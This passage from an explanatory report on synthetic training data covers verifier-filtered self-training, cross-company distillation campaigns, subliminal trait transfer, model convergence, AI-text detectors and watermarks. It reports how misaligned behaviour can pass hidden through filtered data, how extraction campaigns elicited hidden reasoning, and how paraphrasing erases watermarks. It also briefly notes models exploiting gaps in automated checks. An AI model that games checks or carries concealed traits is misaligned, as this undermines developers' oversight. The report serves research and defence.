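*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) uses this method to train models that answer questions about weather data by writing and running code. An attempt counted as successful only if it gave a fully correct answer and used the required tool. Out of roughly 5,700 attempts, a model with 4 billion parameters succeeded in 31.7% and one with 27 billion in 55.0%. The researchers kept at most two successful attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors and shorter answers. Without such a limit, a problem that the model solves 95% of the time would contribute 19 times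 as many examples as one it solves 5% of the time, and the model would mostly practise what it can already do.

The model writes every word of the new training data, but the verifier determines which words stay. Li and colleagues include this in the inequality. If S stands for the verifier's results, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S given D)

The model can gain information only to the extent that the results contain information that the data don't. Sampling provides a variety of attempts to choose from. If the model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one correct solution. If it never solves the problem, there are no correct solutions to select.

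Reinforcement learning uses the same check but also learns from failures. Instead of throwing away weak attempts, the training algorithm makes them less probable.

### How good does the check have to be?

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that a model can often produce good answers without being able to identify them. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The model's first choice was accurate to within 1% for 20.2% of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was accurate for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was accurate for only 19.2%.

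The researchers then trained new models on up to 10 million generated answers. A model trained on unchecked answers was worse than the one that wrote them, even with 50 times as many examples as the original had seen. A perfect check of the answers nearly doubled accuracy.

A check doesn't need to be perfect. Let p be the share of generated answers that are wrong, φ the probability that the verifier keeps a correct answer, and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. After selection, correct answers outnumber wrong ones if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ. This happens when p is below

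p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the verifier keeps 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. That leaves 180 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, so 69% of the remaining answers are correct. The threshold p* is 90%, above the error rate of 80%.

Feng and colleagues proved that a simple model that sorts points into two classes, when trained on unlimited data, is perfectly accurate if the error rate is below p* and always wrong if it is above. The change is this abrupt because the model ends up following the majority of its examples. In the eigenvalue experiment the change was gradual, and with 10 million examples the new model outperformed the old one even when the verifier let through about half of the wrong answers.

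A higher threshold for accepting answers makes the accepted ones more accurate but leaves fewer of them, and it can change which kinds of problem remain. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) treats this tradeoff as a central question in choosing a verifier.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily make a better verifier. In another experiment by Feng and colleagues, Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles, and different models chose which summaries to use for training. Selection by Llama 3, which writes better summaries, worked about as well as choosing at random. Selection by Llama 2 itself did better and produced a model that beat the original. This improvement drew on new information, because the summaries covered many more articles than Llama 2 had trained on. The best results came from comparing each summary with one written by a professional. A model trained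 on the top eighth of the generated summaries by this measure beat one trained on all the professional summaries.

### Checked answers in a current reasoning model

DeepSeek's recent models combine verifiers with distillation. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming. It built a system that can run hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once to test programs and other actions during training.

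DeepSeek then merged the specialists' skills into a single student model. The student wrote its own answers, and at each token the relevant specialist supplied its probabilities for the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. The information in this stage therefore came from the specialists, which had acquired some of it from automatic checks.

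Proof checkers provide the strictest test. In one of DeepSeek's evaluations, the model drafts solutions in ordinary language, discards those it judges faulty and uses the rest to guide a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An answer counts only if a separate program accepts the proof.

### Why essays are harder

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists subjects with ready-made checks: algebra software and proof checkers for mathematics, unit tests for code, databases for factual questions, and the final result for games. These checks are inexpensive to run and consistent, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that flattery has no effect on a program that runs tests. Models can still exploit gaps in the checks. A program may pass every test but fail on a case that nobody tested, and faulty reasoning may produce a correct final number. Proof checkers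 are much harder to exploit in this way, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one.

No program can tell whether an essay is insightful. Developers can break quality down into a list of criteria and have a model check each one, although an essay with full marks could still be dull. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls this approach "semi-verifiable rewards". The score is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. For a persuasive essay, a developer might give 3 points for answering the main counterargument and 2 for a concrete example, and take away 2 for a factual error. An essay that answers the counterargument but has no concrete example and contains an error would score (3 − 2)/5, or 0.2.

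A model can also check its own work. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), the model tries to reconstruct the question from its answer, looks for errors, and checks whether the answer is complete. It repeats these checks and discards the answer if any of them fails. Self-checking may help when spotting a mistake is easier than avoiding one, but it adds no outside information. The eigenvalue experiment also shows how badly a model can misjudge its own answers. For essays, the outside information usually has to come from people, for example by having them choose between two versions.

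Li and colleagues argue that a judge's random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while its biases add up. Over repeated rounds, the judge's influence can outweigh that of the original data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that checking synthetic data improves a model at first, but in the long run the model converges on what the verifier knows, including its errors. If an essay judge gives slightly higher scores to longer answers, repeated training will therefore tend to make the model write too much.

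## What do models pass on to one another?

A model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's preferences, turns of phrase and mistakes along with the skill its developers wanted. How much it picks up depends partly on whether it is trained only on the other model's text or also on the probabilities that model gave to each possible next token.

### Text or full probabilities

Suppose a teacher model reads "The cat sat on the" and gives "mat" a probability of 60%, "sofa" 25%, "floor" 10% and all other tokens together 5%. In hard-label distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher sampled, so it sees one token, perhaps "sofa". In soft-label distillation, it receives the whole distribution, and its loss at that position is

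loss = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v)

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

Averaged over many samples, the loss on sampled text equals this soft-label loss, so both methods move the student towards the same target. But a limited sample misses many rare tokens, while the full distribution gives their probabilities directly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how a preference for an animal passes from one model to another. With full probabilities, a few hundred passages, each used several times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000 distinct ones.

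A student model trained only on the teacher's text doesn't learn to recover from its own errors. In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes the text, and the teacher supplies probabilities at every position. DeepSeek used this method to merge its V4 specialist models.

Distillation takes little compute because the teacher's developers already did the search for correct solutions when they trained it. If a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one correct solution to learn from. A teacher that solves the problem half the time needs about two.

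Competitors can usually see only a model's text, and often only its final answers. A final answer shows little about how the model reached it, so a competitor who wants to copy a reasoning model will try to get the reasoning too.

### Distillation between companies

American developers followed OpenAI's January 2025 suspicions about DeepSeek with more detailed accusations in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Lawfare, a national security publication, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers in June accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised the figure for Alibaba and attributed campaigns to seven laboratories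 based in China.

| Accusation | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | not given | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

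According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that Claude served as a reward model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning before the answer, and Anthropic says the transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

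OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts since early July to make OpenAI's models reproduce reasoning that is normally hidden. The people behind the attempts did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

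DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times by 25 June, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress.

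After American agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, but objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the copying of its models without permission.

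Outsiders can't check the attributions, which rest on network addresses, account metadata and information from other companies. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and supports export controls against China. Still, the alleged scale is large enough to matter. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for R1, so 150,000 exchanges would be a quarter of that number and 151 million would be about 250 times as many. But the counts don't show how many exchanges a company used or how much its models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures also don't measure how much China's AI sector relies on distillation.

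Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. A competitor who collects only useful answers about code has few examples of the original model refusing dangerous requests. But other traits can transfer even when nobody collects examples of them.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through text that never mentions it, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment as follows:

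1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
2. The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every response that contains anything except numbers and separators, or has the wrong format.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction.
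5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

In the best-known result from Cloud's team, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training on the numbers and more than 60% afterwards. Animal preferences also passed through computer code, and misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend) passed through written reasoning. The effect did not appear between models that started from different random parameters.

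The filter fails because the instruction slightly changes the probabilities of many numbers, none of which means "owl" on its own. The student learns those changes. When Cloud's team shuffled the numbers across responses, the effect in GPT-4.1 nano became much weaker, so in that model the signal depended on the order of the numbers as well as on which ones appeared.

### Why a shared starting point matters

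Cloud's team also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. In a simplified version, the student has parameters θ, and the teacher has parameters θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the preference. Let the matrix J describe how much each output on the training inputs changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, that step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Comparing its direction with the teacher's change gives

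Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The product of two directions is negative only if they point more than 90 degrees apart, so the student's step never points away from the change that gave the teacher its preference. The proof holds for any inputs, including lists of numbers. But it requires the student and teacher to share a starting point, because otherwise their matrices differ and the product can be negative.

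The theorem doesn't establish how strong the effect will be. It covers one small step, and the product can be zero, in which case the student learns nothing about owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which the student absorbs a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. In its experiments, adding the student's learned direction to the original model produced the trait, and removing that direction eliminated nearly all of the effect.

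### How general is the effect?

The replications showed that subliminal learning can be strong but fragile. Nief's team used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the model's weights and training a small addition to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 17 million, and a higher rank means more.

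In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 20.8% with rank 8 and 50.4% with rank 32, then fell back to 22.0% with rank 256. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and neither did any preference the researchers tried in Llama 3.1. The effect also depended on the standing instruction that tells the model its name. When the researchers trained the wolf student with the usual "You are Qwen" instruction and removed it for the test, the share dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%. With an instruction that named ChatGPT in both training and testing, it reached 97.9%.

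Nief and colleagues did not find the effect when they trained all the weights, and concluded that LoRA causes it. Tang and colleagues found it when training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters, so Nief and colleagues' conclusion was too broad.

Tang's team also tested whether teacher and student must start from the same parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that they must, because only then does a given bias shift both models' output in the same way. The team trained thousands of students on number lists, using various settings. For each pairing of teacher and student, they counted the students that gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had learned from a model without the preference.

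| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these results are above chance, so transfer doesn't require a common starting point. A common starting point made transfer through numbers much stronger in Pythia models, but not in OLMo models. OLMo pairs with the same starting parameters but different training text had a median gain of 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 points when both differed. In both families, transfer was strongest when teacher and student were the same model. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training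 that also damaged the students' general language ability, which a developer would notice.

When students trained on the teacher's full probabilities, pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage over pairs of different models. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is partly because a teacher's distribution includes a probability for "bear" at every position, even when the text contains no animals. When the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and removed 43 animal names, transfer within the same model fell sharply but did not vanish. With the same restrictions, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. Filtering the text is therefore a weak defence in on-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use.

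In the number experiments, how often each number appeared also carried more of the signal than Cloud's shuffling test suggests. When Tang's team drew numbers at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's, ignoring their order, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

A test for one named trait can miss others. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher with one preference, such as emerald as its favourite colour, often makes related answers more likely in its student as well. Traits can also persist when each student becomes the next teacher. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits that reached the first student faded slowly over the following generations but did not disappear.

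The student may not need to read the teacher's output to pick up its traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own answers, and a judge model with a hidden trait scored each one. The trait affected the scores 10 to 100 times less than everything else the judge rewarded, but the student could still acquire it. Developers who replace human raters with a model therefore also have to check whether its scores pass on traits.

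Most of these experiments concern small models' favourite animals. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* also cites evidence that on-policy distillation can transfer misaligned behaviour. But in ordinary distillation between models with different origins, subliminal transfer through sampled text is probably weak compared with what the student learns from the visible content.

### Names and stories from the web

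Models also learn from one another when crawlers collect chatbot output from the web. Soon after DeepSeek released V3, users noticed that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek later said that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. This could explain the behavior, because a model trained on enough text containing "I am ChatGPT" becomes likely to produce that reply.

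A chatbot giving another model's name is poor evidence of deliberate distillation, and may not even show what the chatbot's own model learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot sometimes used Claude instead of its own model, Kimi, to answer users, and kept the exchanges for training. If a user asked the chatbot its name, it could have correctly said "Claude", and the user could have taken that for an error.

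Text about AI systems might also influence the models trained on it. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

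Tang's team used the same principle to create some of its teachers. The researchers had a Qwen model write documents in which the bear was the animal people love most, and models trained on these documents came to prefer bears. Teachers trained on first-person statements developed a stronger preference than those trained on third-person ones, but passed less of it on.

In both studies, the researchers deliberately added the documents in large numbers. The results show that descriptions can shape behaviour, but not how much the stories about AI already on the web have done so.

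### Are models becoming alike?

If models learn from the same web pages and from one another, their answers may converge. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and had more than 70 models answer 100 of them 50 times each. They used a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared these lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Average similarities between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

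Some passages from different models matched word for word. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang's team suggests shared data sources or contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but can't test either because the companies keep their training data secret. Post-training may contribute too, since human raters tend to favour familiar text.

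Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) question the measurements in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Two descriptions of phone cases will be similar whoever writes them, because they share a subject and a format. When Schaeffer's team compared only responses that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the raw figures suggest. Nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unknown whether people's answers would be more varied.

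The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the responses seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 responses to nearly the same request from 43 of the models that Jiang's team had tested. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the responses and weaving in 3.3%, while many other images appeared less often. Two randomly chosen responses would therefore both use a river 81% of the time. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the request reliably produced more variety, so the models could produce other metaphors but seldom did by default.

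### When models train on each other

These comparisons can't show whether AI-written training data causes the similarity. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) tested this directly in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other’s Outputs?* They fine-tuned two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one on science questions and the other on school mathematics. Both also trained on the same collection of books. Over 15 generations, each model then trained on a mixture of its original data and text written by both models. The table gives the loss at the start and after the last generation.

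| Model and test | Start | No synthetic text | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half the training text was synthetic, each model became much better at the other's subject and hardly worse at its own. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because each model had learned from a dataset the other never saw, and its output passed on some of that information. When all the training text was synthetic, the mathematics model lost much of its skill at mathematics.

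The same exchange made the models more alike. In the half-synthetic version, the similarity of their answers rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science and from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics. Without synthetic text, it fell slightly on both. On the shared books, it rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with the exchange and to 0.59 without it, so training on the same human-written data also makes models more alike.

Vu and colleagues derive both effects in linear regression. At first, each model's weights depend on its own private data and the public data. After the models exchange output, each model's weights become a mixture of what all the datasets support. If all the models have the same mixture, they agree completely. The benefit is largest when the models start with different knowledge and shrinks as they become alike. The experiments involved only two or three small models and no new human text, so they don't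 predict how quickly models would become alike on the web.

### Why similar models make the same mistakes

Models that share data or a teacher also share errors. If a popular web page gives the wrong date for a battle, every model that learned from it may repeat the date, and so may every model trained on their outputs. Their agreement is weak evidence that the date is right.

Suppose three models each get 20% of questions wrong, and a developer accepts the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong at most 10.4% of the time. Suppose instead that half of each model's errors come from a common source, so that all three give the same wrong answer on 10% of questions. The majority is then wrong up to 13.1% of the time. Adding more models can remove the independent errors, but the majority will still be wrong on the shared 10%.

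A similar limit applies when a developer averages numerical estimates, such as scores for an essay. If m models have errors with variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are about as accurate as 1.8 independent ones, and however many are added, they can't be more accurate than two independent ones. Jiang and colleagues give a similar warning about combining models to get more varied ideas. A developer checking a model's output will usually learn more from a source with different information, such as a program that runs the code or a person who knows the subject, than from another model with the same teacher.

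## Can developers still find and recognise human-made data?

Developers who want information from people have to know which text people wrote. They can check when an archive captured a page, run a detection program on the text, or look for a watermark that an AI company added.

### Capture dates

The simplest way to find human-made text is to use a date cutoff. For their rewriting experiments, Roberts and colleagues took natural text from dated web-archive files and dropped every document in a file from 2023 or later. A page captured in 2021 can't contain text generated in 2025, however human that text looks. The cutoff still keeps AI text from ChatGPT's first month and from earlier language models, but Pangram's commercial detector found very little AI text in crawls from before ChatGPT.

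The capture date is only the latest date a page could have been written. Filtering out recently captured pages therefore also discards an essay from 2009 that a crawler first found in 2024. Publication dates would be more precise, but Bestvater and colleagues found them in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages.

The main drawback of this rule is that a model trained under it learns nothing from the web about events, software or research since 2022, and the gap grows every year. This hardly mattered to Roberts and colleagues, who tested their models mostly on school subjects, mathematics, code and older text, but it would matter a lot in a commercial assistant. The rule also discards plenty of human writing. If about 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI, the rule discards nearly two pages without such signs for each page with them. One compromise is to take most text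 from old crawls and add recent pages from places where AI writing is still rare, such as university and government sites.

### Detectors

For newer pages, developers can use detectors, programs that look for statistical patterns typical of AI writing. Dolezal and colleagues tested four of them before choosing one for their study of the web. Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the passage. On passages of up to ten words, Binoculars caught 61.6% of the AI text and wrongly flagged 35% of the human text. On passages of 11 to 50 words, it caught 96.6% and wrongly flagged 17.9%. Above 50 words it was nearly perfect, but its detection rate fell from 100% to 88.6% when the same AI text was inside a web page's HTML code. It also couldn't separate human from AI text in Japanese.

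Pangram v3 made no errors on passages of more than 50 words in any of five languages, but the samples were small. The researchers used 20 AI and 20 human passages for each length range, and a detector with a true error rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right. The newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. Pangram also missed text from two of OpenAI's older models, so it can fail on a model whose style differs from that of modern chatbots.

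Pew's study is a better guide to ordinary web pages. Its samples from before ChatGPT suggest that the open version of Pangram has a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Bestvater and colleagues also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two programs agreed on 96% of them. However, most pages are human-written, so two detectors that rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for this, was 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement. These figures imply that both programs flagged about 3.5% of pages and only one flagged another 4%, so they disagreed on roughly half of the pages that either one flagged. Agreement may be better on recent crawls, since the sample included old pages on which the open version gave false alarms.

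Neither team measured error rates for text that a person wrote and a model then edited or translated, which has no obvious correct label. Pew classified pages by whether they scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and a different threshold would have reclassified many lightly edited pages. In a translation, every fact may come from a person even though the model generated every word. A developer worried about style might discard it, while one looking for facts would probably keep it.

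Even a good detector becomes less useful as AI text spreads. Suppose it catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. For every 1,000 pages, the results are:

| AI share before filtering | AI pages left | Human pages left | AI share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 891 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 495 | 9.2% |
| 90% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The filter divides the ratio of AI to human pages by about ten, whatever the starting ratio. If half of the pages were AI-written, the detector would have to catch 99% of the AI-written ones to bring their share of the remaining pages back to 1.1%.

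A remaining AI share of 9% would by itself raise the squared error by less than 1% in the simple loop with new human data in every generation. But detectors don't miss pages at random. They probably miss the AI pages that most resemble human writing and discard the human pages that most resemble chatbot writing, so formal or formulaic writers may lose more of their work than the average of 1%.

### Marks in the text

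AI companies can make detection easier by marking text as they generate it. A language model often has several plausible next tokens, and a statistical watermark influences the choice among them. According to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, researchers published a method similar to Claude's in 2023, and Google has marked Gemini's text with its own version, SynthID, since 2024. A typical scheme has three steps:

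1. Before each token, a program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves. Without the key, the division looks random.
2. The program slightly raises the probability of every token in one half, then draws the next token as usual.
3. To check a text later, someone with the key recreates the divisions and counts how many tokens come from the favoured halves.

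Text without the watermark contains about 50% favoured tokens by chance. In a passage of T tokens, the count has a standard deviation of √T/2, or about 7 for 200 tokens. If 130 of the 200 are favoured instead of the expected 100, the excess is more than four standard deviations, and chance alone would produce it less than once in 50,000 passages. A 20-token passage with the same proportion has 13 favoured tokens, and chance alone produces at least that many about one time in eight, so the watermark can't be detected reliably in short texts.

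Predictable text is also hard to watermark. After "The capital of France is", there is no good alternative to "Paris", whichever half that word falls in. Android Authority reports that Anthropic confirmed the watermark is weaker in factual passages.

Editing weakens the watermark. If someone rewords the 200-token passage until half of the positions are random again, the expected number of favoured tokens falls from 130 to 115, and about one unmarked passage in 50 would score as high. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing can make the mark undetectable. A developer who has a model rewrite crawled pages would therefore erase most of the watermarks in them.

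The mark can also appear in text whose content came from a person. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of communications staff who use Claude to clean up or translate a press release they drafted themselves.

For training data, the biggest limitation is access to the keys. Anthropic's key identifies only Claude's text, so a developer filtering a crawl would need a detector from every major AI company. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and to companies that must check their own Claude output. Rival laboratories that want to clean a crawl aren't among them, though Anthropic plans to widen access. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out.

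### What EU law now requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable format. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the market on or after that date, while older systems had until 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

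A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Anthropic signed it and marks text from supported models worldwide. Some critics objected that influencing a model's word choices must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

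The law doesn't require companies to mark AI-generated material that was in circulation before 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt, though the European Commission recommends marking it where feasible. Most AI text from the nearly four years between ChatGPT's release and that date will therefore stay unmarked. Marks can help developers remove some newer AI text, but a missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the page.

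### Getting access to human text

Much human writing is also hard to collect. Website owners can require payment or a login, or use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Bestvater and colleagues note that Common Crawl probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins. Newspapers and academic publishers use both, so a free crawl is likely to contain too little professional writing and too much of what companies publish to attract visitors. Developers that sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose models must publish which crawlers they use and how these respond to robots.txt, so that website owners know which ones to block.

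Developers can pay for a licence instead, but few prices are public. The Chinese trade article *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (TMTPost) cites Oli Huggins, an executive at the publisher Packt, as saying that AI companies offer about $10 per book for a permanent training licence, which Huggins calls economically unattractive. The figure comes from one executive, who has an interest in higher prices.

However, it is close to what a developer might pay for a printed copy. *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) quotes the Washington Post's account of court documents about Anthropic's Project Panama. Within about a year of early 2024, Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars to buy millions of books and cut off their spines for scanning. It often bought tens of thousands at a time, some from the used-book sellers Better World Books and World of Books. This suggests a cost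 of very roughly $10 per book.

A US federal judge ruled that training on legally purchased books was fair use. So, at least in the United States, a developer that can buy and scan a used copy of a book has little reason to pay much more for a licence. Anthropic separately paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Reports of bulk book purchases multiplied in 2026. *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026) describes how a bookseller hid a tracking device in an anonymous order of around 1,000 books. The order ended up at an Amazon site in Las Vegas, where employees say they cut the bindings off books and scan them. Amazon confirmed only that it buys books to develop and improve its products. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a company called 2077AI emailed the Dutch antiquarian bookseller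 Pieter de Vries to request 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, for shipment to China. The email didn't mention AI, and 2077AI didn't answer questions about its purpose.

The claim that buyers want old books because the books contain no AI text comes mostly from a seller. The book database company ISBNdb advertised orders of 1,000 to one million books for AI training and promised, as quoted by beSpacific, that print from before language models is "structurally guaranteed to be free of this contamination". 404 Media reported that after press coverage, ISBNdb withdrew the offer, called it a test of market interest and denied ever buying, scanning or selling a book for AI training. Developers have another good reason to buy books, because much of the text isn't online.

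Books contain too little text to replace the web. If an average book has 100,000 tokens, two million books would provide 200 billion, less than 1% of the 30 trillion tokens of human text on which Microsoft pretrained MAI-Thinking-1. At $10 each, the books would cost $20 million. Books are more useful for their specialised knowledge and because their dates are hard to fake.

### Does it matter who wrote the text?

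Some developers would answer that they should judge text by its quality and ignore its origin, and good evidence supports them. In Roberts and colleagues' experiments, the best mixture for mathematics and code consisted entirely of AI rewrites. A filter that removes AI text would discard those rewrites and keep human-written spam. In the theory of strong model collapse, the damage depends on how far the training data differs from the target, regardless of who wrote it.

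Roberts and colleagues removed recent web pages to keep AI text out, then added AI rewrites of existing documents. The two choices are consistent because the researchers knew which model had written the rewrites and from which documents, and they could vary the share of rewrites and measure the effect. A developer has none of this information about the AI text in a web crawl.

Whether a person or an AI wrote a page can also matter when every page is good. Quality filters usually score one document at a time, so they can't detect that a collection lacks variety. If 900 of 1,000 well-written essays compare time to a river, all 900 can pass. Rewrites also share the errors of their source. If an AI clearly rewrites one report of a bridge closure nine times, the nine versions don't make the report any more credible.

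Some text is valuable because a particular person wrote it. A model can write a convincing restaurant review without anyone having eaten there, or a fluent passage in a dialect using phrases that no speaker of it would use. Developers also need text of known human origin for testing. If AI text gets into the held-out documents, a model can lower its loss on them by imitating other models.

A developer has another reason to remove its own models' output from training data, since hidden traits pass most easily between closely related models. It can also detect this output more reliably than other AI-generated text because it holds the watermark key.

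Origin matters even more for preference ratings than for text. If a paid worker asks a chatbot which answer is better and copies its choice, the rating may look sensible but contain little information about human preferences.

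## What new information does a human preference rating add?

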